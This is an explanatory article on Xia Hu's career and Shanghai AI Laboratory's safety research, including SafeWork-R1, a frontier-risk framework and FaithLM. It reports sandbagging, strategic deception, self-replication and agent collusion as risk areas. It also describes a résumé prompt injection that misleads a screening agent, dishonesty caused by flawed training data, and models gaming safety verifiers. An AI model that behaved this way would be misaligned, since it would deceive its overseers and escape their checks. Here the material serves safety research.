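# Xia Hu's move from Rice University to Shanghai AI Laboratory and their work on trustworthy AI

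## Xia Hu's career at Rice and their position in Shanghai

Xia Hu (胡侠), who also publishes as Xia "Ben" Hu, is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Hu spent more than a decade at American universities and became a full professor at Rice University in Houston, Texas, where they directed the data science center. By January 2026 they had taken a senior post at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds large AI models and studies their safety.

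Part of Hu's research in the United States falls under trustworthy AI, the study of how to make AI systems reliable, explainable, fair, private and robust enough to depend on. In Shanghai, Hu's name has appeared on papers about AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or their own behaviour. Public documents show where Hu works, but there is much weaker evidence of when Hu moved, and weaker still of what Hu is in charge of.

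### From Beihang to Rice

Hu earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Beihang University in Beijing and a doctorate at Arizona State University under the computer scientist Huan Liu. In a copy of their Rice web page, Hu also lists an internship at Microsoft Research, time as a visiting student with Tat-Seng Chua at the National University of Singapore, and postdoctoral work at Arizona State and the Phoenix Veterans Affairs health care system.

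Hu next worked at Texas A&M University, where they were an assistant professor in March 2017, according to the university's *Hu Receives NSF Grant for Research on Novel Algorithms* (2017). The grant, from the US National Science Foundation, funded work on "attributed networks", in which every node has its own data as well as links to other nodes, such as a social network that also holds its users' demographic details. The project aimed to develop algorithms that turn each node into an "embedding", a short list of numbers that other programs can use. In 2018, Hu received a CAREER award, the foundation's grant for early-career faculty.

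Hu's research group, the DATA Lab, began at Texas A&M and moved to Rice with them. Coursalytics' *Xia Hu*, a copy of an earlier Rice biography, lists Hu as an associate professor directing the lab. That text probably dates from 2021 or the first half of 2022, because its latest award is from 2021 and it lacks the Outstanding Paper Award that Hu later listed from ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. The later web page lists Hu as a full professor, with awards up to 2023 and a conference post in 2024, so the promotion came between the two versions.

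In both texts Hu describes the group's aim as "automated and interpretable" machine learning, meaning systems that need less expert tuning and that people can understand. Both also list the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, among the group's funders. Hu was therefore interested in explanation well before the move.

The only source for Hu's directorship of Rice's data science center is Hefei University of Technology's *Efficient LLM Serving via Lossy Computation* (2026), a notice for a talk Hu was due to give in January 2026. Its biography also lists Hu as co-founder and chief scientist of a company, AIPOW, but gives no founding date or description of the business. It credits Hu with more than 200 papers and more than 40,000 citations.

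### AutoKeras, recommendation and anomaly detection

Hu's biographies repeatedly mention a few projects, including AutoKeras, free software that automatically searches for a neural network suited to a user's data, so that people without deep expertise can build one. According to Hu's Rice page, AutoKeras is the most used automated deep learning system on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with over 8,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 1,000 forks (copies that other developers make to work on).

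Sources credit different people for AutoKeras. According to the Hefei biography, Hu led its development. GitNation, which organises conferences for programmers, names Haifeng Jin, then a doctoral student in the DATA Lab at Texas A&M, as its creator and project lead. Both accounts can be true if Hu led as head of the group and Jin designed and ran the project, which is how most university software is developed. Hu's own wording on the Rice page, "developed by our group", best fits this explanation.

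Neural collaborative filtering predicts which items a person will like from many people's past choices, using a neural network to learn how users' tastes and items' features combine. The method was added to TensorFlow, Google's widely used machine-learning software, according to both of Hu's later biographies. Anomaly detection finds data points that break a normal pattern, such as a sensor reading that points to a failing machine. On the Rice page, Hu mentions the use of anomaly detection in an Apple production system; the Hefei biography also lists products from Nvidia, General Electric and Trane, a maker of air-conditioning equipment. These claims about commercial use come from Hu's own page and a speaker's biography, which speakers usually supply themselves, not from the companies.

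When Hu moved to Shanghai, their reputation rested mainly on useful, widely adopted tools. None of this work was AI safety in the narrow sense, though anomaly detection came closest, since catching faults early is part of making a system reliable.

### When Hu moved

Neither Rice nor the laboratory is known to have announced the move, so its date must be inferred from indirect evidence. The latest possible date is the best established. On 8 January 2026, Hefei University of Technology gave Hu's workplace as Shanghai AI Laboratory and listed the Rice posts as former ones (曾任, "previously served as"). That wording suggests that Hu did not keep the Rice chair while visiting or working part-time in Shanghai.

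The earliest date for the move is less certain. DBLP, the standard online bibliography of computer science, lists Rice as Hu's affiliation in a version of its entry *Xia Ben Hu* whose newest papers date from March 2025. But the affiliation is attached to Hu's profile rather than to each paper, and such profiles often lag behind a change of job, so Hu could have left Rice somewhat earlier than the entry implies.

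*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, posted in December 2025 and cited in *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren, Qian and colleagues, 2026), helps to narrow the gap. Hu is listed last, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work. The other authors include Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao, both of Shanghai AI Laboratory. A study like this takes some months, so Hu was probably working with the laboratory's staff by the autumn of 2025, but may not yet have been employed there.

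Hu most likely changed employers between the spring and the end of 2025, judging from affiliations and author lists, which do not show the exact month. Neither Hu nor either employer is known to have given a reason for the move.

### The laboratory and Hu's two titles

Zhou Bowen has been director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory since April 2024, according to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, after fourteen years at IBM and four at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, where Zhou ran the cloud and AI business. Zhou is also vice chair of the committee on AI standards at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

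Safety is only one of the laboratory's concerns. Zhou (2026), *“AGI4S六问”之再思考* ("Rethinking the six questions of AGI4S"), a speech at Shanghai's Pujiang Innovation Forum in September 2026, was almost entirely about scientific discovery. AGI4S stands for "AGI for Science", the laboratory's name for a partnership in which AI and science improve each other. Zhou presented the laboratory's own discovery platform and said the goal was an AGI4S that people can trust and that can evolve with them. The laboratory therefore uses the language of trust well outside its safety teams, and a scientist there could work on trustworthy models without belonging to a safety team.

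Hu holds two titles under Zhou. The first, 主任助理, means "assistant to the director". In Chinese institutions this is commonly a junior leadership rank rather than a secretarial job, and its holder oversees part of the organisation's work. Hu's area of responsibility is not public. The second title, 领军科学家, means "leading scientist" and marks seniority in research.

Other people at the laboratory have held the same titles. A set of researchers' biographies from the University of Hong Kong gives both to Qiao Yu, who works on computer vision, deep learning and robotics. It also lists as a leading scientist a Professor Lin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who also specialises in computer vision and kept a university post alongside the laboratory one. The titles therefore place Hu near the top of the organisation and close to its director, but researchers in quite different fields hold them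 too. Nobody could infer from the titles that Hu works on safety or runs a team.

### Trustworthy AI and AI safety

Whether Hu leads "trustworthy AI" or "AI safety" in Shanghai matters because the two fields grew out of different concerns, though they overlap a good deal and many researchers move between them.

Research on trustworthy AI starts with systems that people already use. If a program predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, a researcher in this field asks whether it is as accurate for one ethnic group as for another, whether a doctor can see why it raised an alarm, whether it leaks patients' records, and whether it still works when the hospital buys a new scanner. A failure in any of these areas does damage even if the program is simple and has no goals of its own.

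AI safety, as the laboratory practises it, is more concerned with severe harm from very capable systems. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, define "frontier" risks as "high-severity risks associated with general-purpose AI models". Their framework covers seven areas:

- cyber attacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception
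- AI research and development that escapes human control
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other machines without supervision
- collusion between AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps

Fairness and privacy, which are central to trustworthy AI, are not among the seven.

The deeper difference is that safety researchers cannot assume, as most work on trustworthiness does, that a well-designed test will reveal how a system behaves. Liu and colleagues include the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation to hide what it can do. A low score from such a model does not show a lack of ability, and better test questions alone will not fix the problem. Safety researchers therefore have to examine how the model responds to being tested.

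The fields overlap most clearly in explanation. *AgentDoG*, a system that monitors AI agents, uses methods from explainable AI to trace an unsafe action back to the step and the sentence that triggered it. In one case, a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé, telling the screening program that the check has already succeeded, and the program wrongly books an interview. The tracing method identifies the hidden sentence among the ordinary details around it. A specialist in explanation can do this work without changing fields, even though its purpose is to stop an agent from acting against its user's wishes.

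Chinese also uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security, so an English account of a Chinese team may call the same work "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy" depending on the translator. A job description translated with one of these words is weak evidence of the person's field.

### Evidence that Hu leads work on trustworthy AI

No official document is known to state that Hu heads a trustworthy AI or safety team at the laboratory. Such a statement from the laboratory would settle the matter.

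The Hefei notice includes a dated event biography of Hu, which is normally the best evidence of a post after an official statement. It is good evidence of Hu's rank and employer but not of their duties, because it names no team and describes Hu's field simply as machine learning and artificial intelligence. Hu's talk was about running large language models (LLMs, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language) with less memory.

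Author lists are the most specific evidence of Hu's position in Shanghai, though they usually count for less because they record who contributed to one piece of work, not who holds which job. *AgentDoG*, from January 2026, lists two "Scientific Directors", Xia Hu and Chaochao Lu, ahead of the project's co-leaders, Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao. The frontier-risk report of February 2026 lists three "co-leads", a more junior role, first and names Hu and Shao as corresponding authors, who answer for a paper after it appears. Hu therefore had a senior role on two of the laboratory's safety projects within about two months of the first document that places Hu at the laboratory.

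The Xia Hu listed on *AgentDoG* is almost certainly the former Rice professor, because the Hefei biography places that professor at the same laboratory in the same month as the paper. A slight doubt remains because the name is not rare, and DBLP keeps a separate page to distinguish the people who share it.

Secondhand descriptions, such as a journalist's or former colleague's remark that Hu runs trustworthy AI in Shanghai, are the weakest evidence. They would count only if they traced back to something the laboratory or Hu had written.

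SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a participant's biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists Lu, not Hu, as "Lead of Safe AI" at the laboratory in April 2025. That was probably before Hu arrived, and the laboratory may have reorganised since. Hu may now oversee Lu's work from the director's office, or the two may share the scientific direction as equals, as a plain reading of the *AgentDoG* credits suggests. The documents are consistent with either arrangement. They support calling Hu a senior scientist who helps to direct safety projects at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but none of them supports the title "head of trustworthy AI".

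## Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety teams and what they have published

The laboratory's safety research was well under way before Hu arrived. By the end of 2025, its staff had published a guiding principle for AI development, a model trained to reason about safety, and a framework for managing severe risks. Hu is not listed in a leading role in that early work, but appears in senior positions from January 2026.

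### The people and their titles

The laboratory's AI safety centre appears under two English names. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists the affiliation "Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI". NICE AI Talk's *Challenges in AI Safety*, a lecture notice from 2025 or later, lists Dongrui Liu as a "Young Scientist" at the "Trustworthy and Safe AI Center". These are almost certainly two translations of one Chinese name. Yang and colleagues also treat trustworthiness as a broad form of safety and mostly do not distinguish the two, so a specialist in either field could work at the centre.

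SCAI listed Chaochao Lu as "Lead of Safe AI" in April 2025. By July, Lu was the overall technical lead of the project described in *SafeWork-R1* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), with Jing Shao and Yingchun Wang as co-leads.

Wang may also work on governance. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, on China's updated framework for AI safety governance. In a commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, Wang said the framework's core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The name and employer suggest that this is the same Wang, in which case the laboratory's governance and technical staff overlap.

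None of these sources places Hu in the centre or shows who reports to Hu, so project credits remain the best guide to Hu's position. *SafeWork-R1* defines a "Scientific Director" as the person responsible for a project's strategy and organisation, and lists Zhou Bowen in that role. In May 2026 Hu held the same title on the project for testing and training agents described in *Safactory* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Yingchun Wang was one of Hu's two co-directors, while Lu, Liu and Shao were ordinary contributors. Hu therefore ranked above several of the laboratory's best-known safety researchers on that project, but the credits do not show whether Hu manages them outside it.

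### The AI-45° Law

Zhou proposed the laboratory's guiding principle, the AI-45° Law, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). Despite its name, the principle is a recommendation.

The idea starts from a graph that plots each model's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis. Along a 45-degree line from the origin, the two scores are equal, and any gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. A model below the line is more capable than it is safe. Yang and colleagues call this state "crippled AI" and argue that most current development is heading there. A model above the line is safer than its capability requires. The law's proponents consider this a problem too, because excessive caution may hold back useful technology, but they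 accept short departures in either direction.

The region below the line has two thresholds. The "red line" marks irreversible, catastrophic outcomes. Yang and colleagues list self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception, following the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. The "yellow line" is an earlier warning. A model that has not reached it needs only basic testing, while one that crosses it needs stricter checks.

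The 2024 paper presents the line as an ideal. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds real models to the graph, using capability and safety scores from an online ranking. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, scored much higher on capability than on safety. The caption names the ranking but not the tests behind each score.

Those tests matter a great deal, because capability and safety have no common unit. If a ranking replaces an easy mathematics test with a hard one, every model's capability score falls and every point moves left, towards or across the line, although no model has become safer. The results in *SafeWork-R1* make the problem concrete. Zhou, Lu and colleagues gave six models one set of reasoning tests and two sets of tests that could each stand for "safety": one on harmful requests and one on human values. The averages, in per cent, were:

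| Model | General reasoning | Safety tests | Values tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2 | 81.6 | 44.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 84.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.2 | 63.4 | 49.9 |
| SafeWork-R1 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 64.9 |

Five of the six models lie above the line when the vertical axis shows the safety tests, but five of the six lie below it when the axis shows the values tests. Researchers can still use the graph to track one model over time if the tests stay fixed, but they cannot use it to show that the industry as a whole is unbalanced until they agree on what to measure and how to scale it.

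### Intrinsic safety and the ICML position paper

The laboratory prefers to stay near the line through "intrinsic safety" (内生安全), meaning safety built into a model's own workings. According to Liu's lecture notice, this is meant to replace the usual practice of testing a finished model and then adjusting it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The notice says RLHF teaches a model to refuse sensitive questions but leaves the sensitive knowledge inside it.

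Yang and colleagues set out three layers of techniques, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The lowest layer fits a model to examples of good behaviour. The middle layer lets people inspect and correct the model's reasoning. In the top layer, the model works out what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and corrects itself. Most current methods belong to the lower two layers.

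Youbang Sun, Xiang Wang, Jie Fu, Chaochao Lu and Zhou Bowen developed the idea in *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*, a paper for ICML 2026. Position papers argue for a view and need not report experiments. They contrast "Make AI Safe", which adds protection to a finished system, with "Make Safe AI", which builds it in. They call a system "resistant" if it withstands threats its designers know about, and "resilient" if it recovers from threats nobody foresaw and comes out stronger.

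They base this on the immune system, which learns from exposure to disease. A fast model would answer users in real time while a slower one checks difficult cases, and the fast model would gradually absorb what the slower one learns. Both would train in a "safety wind tunnel", a simulation in which one program looks for weaknesses and another verifies the response.

The argument that such a system stays safe has the form of a mathematical induction:

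1. Developers verify that the system is safe at the start.
2. They design each upgrade so that a safe system remains safe.
3. By repeating the second step, they keep the system safe indefinitely.

If an upgrade fails or a new kind of danger appears, developers halt the system, redefine what counts as safe and restart from a verified version.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in the second step. The induction works only if that step holds every time, and testing can only show that it is likely to hold. If each upgrade had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance of 100 upgrades without a failure would be about 37%. Restarting helps only when the failure is reversible. Sun and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that organisms can tolerate individual failures but advanced AI "cannot afford irreversible catastrophic errors". This weakens the comparison with immunity, which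 develops partly through illness.

The wind tunnel is their best reply, because failures in a simulation do no damage. It works for dangers that the simulation reproduces. But resilience is supposed to cover dangers that nobody anticipated, and a designer cannot knowingly put those into a simulation, so the proposal is more convincing on resistance than on resilience.

Sun and colleagues also take the contested position that AI systems should form their own "safety-aligned" goals under continual supervision, on the grounds that these would keep behaviour consistent in new situations. They cite the hypothesis that risk is greatest when a system combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own, from which some researchers conclude that developers should build AI as a tool without such goals. Giving a system its own goals makes a mistake more serious, because a system with slightly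 wrong goals might resist correction, whereas a tool would only give a bad answer.

### SafeWork-R1

SafeWork-R1, from July 2025, is the laboratory's main attempt to put the AI-45° Law into practice. Zhou, Lu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images. They trained it on worked examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, in which automatic verifiers scored the model's answers and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage trained general ability first, then ability and safety together. Later stages rewarded shorter reasoning and taught the model to search for information and state how confident it was.

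The average score on four safety tests rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 84.1%. The 46.54% improvement in the abstract appears to be a relative gain, since this average rose by 25.8 percentage points. General reasoning also improved, from 61.2% to 68.9%, which supports the claim that safety and capability can rise together. On tests that required searching for facts, confident wrong answers fell from 43% to 8% of responses. GPT-4.1 was more accurate on those tests (49% against 43%) but gave confident wrong answers 46% of the time.

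The team also tested a way to steer the model as it writes. At each step the model proposes four continuations, and three small scoring models rate each one for safety, values and knowledge. The program picks the continuation with the highest weighted total:

total = w₁ × safety + w₂ × values + w₃ × knowledge

The weights depend on the context. On the team's own set of 1,000 safety prompts, steering raised the score from 77.1 to 93.8, but it raised the knowledge score only from 74.7 to 75.6. According to the team, this is because safe answers to dangerous requests tend to look alike, whereas good factual answers vary too much for a scoring model to recognise easily.

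One reason for caution about the results is that the model got worse at following instructions. Its score on IF-Eval, which measures this ability, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The paper describes this as no significant drop, but 11 points is a substantial loss for anyone who needs a model to do exactly as asked.

In some tests, evaluators tried to talk SafeWork-R1 out of its safety rules. It gave harmless responses 90% of the time in long conversations, compared with 81% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the laboratory scored the responses with its own safety verifier, and verifiers of this kind had also guided the training. A model can learn to score well on a verifier without becoming equally safe. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful. The four safety benchmarks are better evidence because they are published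 tests that other researchers can rerun, although Chao Yang, one of the leads on SafeWork-R1, helped design one of them, MM-SafetyBench. The comparison models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

One analysis is close to Hu's long-standing interest in explanation. The researchers measured, word by word, how much information the model's internal state carried about a safe reference answer. They found sharp peaks at words such as "Remember", "Legal" and "Avoid", and took them as a sign that safety had entered the model's reasoning. The peaks show a correlation, and showing that they cause the safer answers would require altering the internal state at those words and checking whether the answer changed.

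### The risk framework and its assessments

In 2025 the laboratory wrote its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. AI45Lab's website for the project divides risks into four domains: misuse, loss of control, accidents and harm to society as a whole. For each risk, evaluators consider where people will use the system, who or what might cause the harm, and which ability would make the harm possible.

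The framework turns the law's two lines into three zones. In the green zone, developers may release a model and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they must add protection and control the release. In the red zone, they must suspend development, deployment or both.

In the first assessment, in July 2025, Liu and colleagues placed no model in the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's opinions. The team could not rule out a yellow rating for most models on biological and chemical risks, and said a firmer judgement needed more detailed study.

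The February 2026 update, version 1.5, covered 13 models: seven that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, and six that companies keep private, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues revised five of the seven risk areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. Their main findings were:

- **Cyberattacks:** models solved easy and medium security exercises but failed those that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from their own errors.
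- **Deception:** when only 1–5% of the training data was flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects as well.
- **Persuasion:** newer reasoning models were markedly more persuasive than earlier ones. A training method reduced the shift in a model's own opinions under persuasion by up to 62%.
- **Self-modifying agents:** agents that built up their own memories and tools picked up unsafe habits, and written safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

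The deception result matters most in practice, because developers can hardly guarantee that 99% of a huge training set is sound. In the study, reducing the share of bad data improved honesty only slightly.

The evaluation closed on 31 January 2026, so it doesn't cover models released later that year. The text lists Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral among the model families tested, but none of them is in the table of 13, perhaps because the list was reused from the earlier version. It is also risky to read the two assessments as a trend, because the later one has new and harder scenarios, which may account for a change in results.

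Concordia AI has since worked with another partner, the model developer Z.AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from both organizations but none from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Safactory

Hu, Wang and colleagues designed Safactory for agents, whose failures often build up over many steps. Testers can find out whether a model will say something harmful by asking it a single question, but they can't find out that way whether an agent will delete the wrong files halfway through a long task.

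The system links three platforms. The first runs many agents at once in simulated phones, computers and physical environments, and introduces disturbances while they work. The second records every step and selects the useful examples. The third trains the agents on those examples, and they then return to the simulation to be tested again. The aim is to make safety testing continuous, whereas most developers now test before release and patch problems as they find them.

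DataElf is a tool that estimates how valuable a piece of training data is. It scored 66.7 on a test of school mathematics, compared with 62.6 for the next-best tool. On a test of general instruction-following, it scored 64.3, close to the best rival's 64.9. These scores measure how useful the selected data is, not how safe the resulting agents are.

The Safactory paper calls the system "a starting point rather than a finished solution". It calls for more realistic environments and says that software still struggles to judge whether an agent behaved safely over a long task. If the automatic judge misses a failure, the system may store the example as a success and train the agent to repeat it.

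### Hu's name in the author lists

| Work | Date | Hu's credit |
|---|---|---|
| AI-45° Law, Yang and colleagues | December 2024 | None |
| *SafeWork-R1* | July 2025 | Not among the directors, leads or core contributors |
| Risk assessment 1.0, Liu and colleagues | July 2025 | None |
| *R²AI*, Sun and colleagues | September 2025 | None |
| *AgentDoG* | January 2026 | Scientific director, with Lu |
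| Risk assessment 1.5, Liu and colleagues | February 2026 | Corresponding author, with Shao |
| *Safactory* | May 2026 | Scientific director |
| ICML position paper, Sun and colleagues | 2026 | None |

The dates fit a move in 2025. The ICML paper fits too, despite seeming to be an exception, because it has the same five authors as the September 2025 version. Hu is not credited with helping to formulate the AI-45° Law or the theory of resistance and resilience. Hu's later credits are for work on testing, monitoring and training AI systems.

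### The laboratory's role in policy

The laboratory also takes part in AI policy as a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety. Xinhua Silk Road, a state news service, reported in August 2025 that nearly 100 large models had gone through the laboratory's safety testing platform and that it had trained more than 200 companies in Shanghai. The article is promotional and gives no results for the models, but it indicates that the laboratory's work reaches industry as well as other researchers.

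At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Zhou compared AI development to climbing a mountain, rejecting the common picture of a tug-of-war between safety and progress, according to Fan and Jiang (2026) in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文* ("Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory"). Zhou said climbers must make sure of their footing at every step, and can neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety. Zhou also distinguished the risks of AI as a tool, which can attack computer systems or repair them, from the risks of AI as a thinking agent, which Zhou likened to a tiger cub that may turn on people when it grows up.

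The climbing comparison is stricter than the AI-45° Law in one respect, because a climber needs safe footing before each step, whereas the law allows temporary lapses. It is also harder to reconcile with the laboratory's framework. The framework requires developers to suspend work when a model is in the red zone, and a climber who finds no safe foothold may have to stop.

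## Hu's research and public statements on trustworthy models

Hu has published dozens of papers relevant to trustworthy AI but made hardly any public remarks about it, so the papers reveal far more about their interest in the subject. The most relevant is *FaithLM*, which is about whether an explanation of a language model's answer is true. It appeared in March 2026 at a European conference on computational linguistics, with Hu last among eleven authors, but the project dates from Hu's time in Texas. A 2024 version lists Rice, three other American universities and Meta, and no Chinese institution. *FaithLM* is therefore evidence of the expertise Hu took to Shanghai, but it reveals little about their duties there.

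### Why a fluent explanation can be wrong

An LLM can write a convincing explanation for almost any answer, including one it reached for other reasons. For example, a hospital's model might advise against a treatment because the patient is a woman, but give her blood pressure as the reason. A doctor who trusts that explanation would check her blood pressure and miss the bias.

*Walk the Talk* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) found real cases of this kind. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the bias that had influenced the answer. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had mattered. The problem seems to be common. Zhao and Daumé measured how strongly explanations support their answers, and judged more than 62% of model-written explanations inconsistent with the answer.

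A faithful explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of the term. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can be causally faithful, meaning that the answer depends on it. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the answer, but it can still describe the decision accurately. *FaithLM* deals with explanations written after the answer.

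Researchers used to test explanations by deletion. If an explanation says that certain words in the question mattered, they remove those words and see how much the model's confidence in its answer drops:

fidelity = f(X) − f(X without the words)

Here X is the question and f(X) is the probability that the model gives its original answer. Deletion works when the explanation is a set of highlighted words, but it fails when the explanation includes a fact that isn't in the question, because there is nothing to delete.

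### How FaithLM tests and improves an explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, contradict the explanation instead. If it gives the real reason for an answer, they argue, then telling the model the opposite should change the answer. The test has five steps:

1. The target model answers a question.
2. A second model, the explainer, reads the question and the answer and writes an explanation.
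3. The explainer writes a statement with the opposite meaning.
4. The target model answers the question again, with the opposite statement placed before it.
5. The program scores the explanation by how far the answer moved.

In symbols, with E for the explanation and ¬E for its opposite:

score = f(X) − f(X given ¬E)

The first version, *FaithLM* (2024), uses the example of a model being asked whether the positive poles of two magnets pull each other closer. The model answers "no", and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. The program then gives the model the opposite statement, that similar poles pull each other closer, and the answer changes to "yes".

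To use invented numbers, if the model gave "no" a probability of 0.9 at first and 0.2 after the contradiction, the explanation would score 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A poor explanation, such as "magnets contain metal", would score close to zero because denying it would hardly affect the answer.

The explainer uses the same score to improve its explanations. It receives its earlier attempts with their scores and writes a new explanation that should score higher, stopping after 20 rounds or as soon as the target model's answer flips. In one sample, the target model has answered that an apple tree is likely to grow on farmland. The explanation that apple trees are abundant on farmland mostly repeats the answer and scores 0. A score of 1 goes to the explanation that they need open space and fertile soil, which gives a reason that the program can contradict.

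A separate loop improves the request that the explainer receives by testing a wording on a batch of questions, averaging the scores, and prompting for a better wording. Neither loop needs access to the target model's internal workings, so researchers can also use the method on commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect. But the explainer sees only the question and the answer, so it has to guess, and its explanations often contain phrases like "the model may have predicted".

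### What FaithLM's results show

The 2024 experiments used 500 commonsense questions, 300 reading-comprehension questions and 500 cause-and-effect questions. The target models were the small models Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, and the explainers were GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2. All four are now several generations old. The team compared *FaithLM* with two simpler methods: asking once for an explanation, and treating the model's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation.

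*FaithLM* scored higher on all three sets. In an extra test on medical exam questions, contradicting *FaithLM*'s explanations flipped the answer about 96% of the time, compared with 70% for explanations from a single request and 47% for step-by-step reasoning.

This comparison favours *FaithLM* because it gets up to 20 attempts at the score that decides the result, while the single request gets one. If each request had an independent 70% chance of success, three requests would produce at least one success about 97% of the time, even without learning from earlier attempts. The true figure would be lower because attempts at the same question are not really independent. A fair comparison would use the best of 20 ordinary explanations, which the 2024 version does not include.

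Chance may also have helped, because the target models ran at settings that add some randomness to their answers. If an answer had a 5% chance of flipping at random on each attempt, it would flip at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time. *ICE*, a later framework for testing explanations, guards against this by comparing each explanation with random ones. In a third of the set-ups it covered, the explanations did worse than the random baseline.

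A more basic difficulty is that the opposite statement can give the answer away. In one published case about a child who tests electricity, the model wrongly answers that this would "cause fire", and the explainer attributes the error to the model confusing an electric shock with a fire. The opposite statement begins by stating that the model "correctly predicted that testing electricity would not cause a fire". A model that treats this as true has to drop its answer, whatever the original reason for it.

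The magnet example has a milder form of the same problem. A model might have answered "no" because it had memorised the question, and would still change its answer when told that similar poles attract. The change shows that the statement can influence the model, but not that the model originally relied on the fact. A useful control would be to contradict a relevant fact that the explanation did not mention. If the answer changes just as often, the score measures how easily contradictions change the model's answers.

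Counting flips also ignores how much the model's confidence changes. A fall from 51% to 49% can flip an answer, while a fall from 99% to 51% may not. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) criticised an older test for this and for letting an explanation pass by repeating the whole question, which always includes the word that mattered. *FaithLM* may have a similar loophole, since an explanation with five reasons can pass if only one of them matters, with no penalty for the other four.

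The team used two language classifiers to check whether the opposite statements were real contradictions. On a sample of 100 questions, the classifiers labeled up to 86% as contradictions on the commonsense set and up to 82% on the cause-and-effect set, so at least 14% failed the check. The team also found that *FaithLM*'s explanations were closer than its rivals' to explanations written by people. That makes them more plausible to a reader, but a model may not reach its answers the way a person would.

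The 2026 version adds a theoretical argument that the score is a "sound and discriminative" measure of faithfulness. Any such proof depends on assumptions about how models respond to contradiction, and responses like the one in the electricity case could violate them. The choice of test also matters, since scores in the *ICE* experiments differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the researchers altered the text.

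Explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether reading a model's explanations helped an observer predict its behaviour, and found that it consistently did. If *FaithLM*'s explanations passed the same test, that would be more convincing than a higher score on the measure used to produce them.

### Earlier work on explanation, privacy and security

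Hu's earlier research includes the DARPA-funded work on explainable AI and a 2019 survey of interpretable machine learning, written with two colleagues and cited in *FaithLM*. Researchers in this area distinguish local explanations, which account for one decision, from global ones, which describe how a model works overall. *FaithLM* produces local explanations.

Hu was last author of *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021), a study of how language models get the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a model judging whether two sentences contradict each other might learn to look for the word "not", and so do well on familiar data but badly elsewhere. The team found that models preferred clues from the most common words and picked up such shortcuts very early in training. They then measured how much each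 training example encouraged a shortcut, and trained the model to be less confident on the examples that did so most. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar data without hurting results on familiar data.

The earlier research on shortcuts examines what drove an answer. *FaithLM* follows naturally from it by examining whether an explanation of that answer is correct.

Hu's name is also on several papers about privacy and security:

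- **Privacy:** Tang, Lueck and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models*, showed that an outsider could sometimes work out whether a document was in a summarising model's training data, using only the model's public interface.
- **Misuse of released models:** Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, proposed releasing a model in a mathematically altered form that hides its original parameters and runs slowly, which makes large-scale unauthorised use harder.
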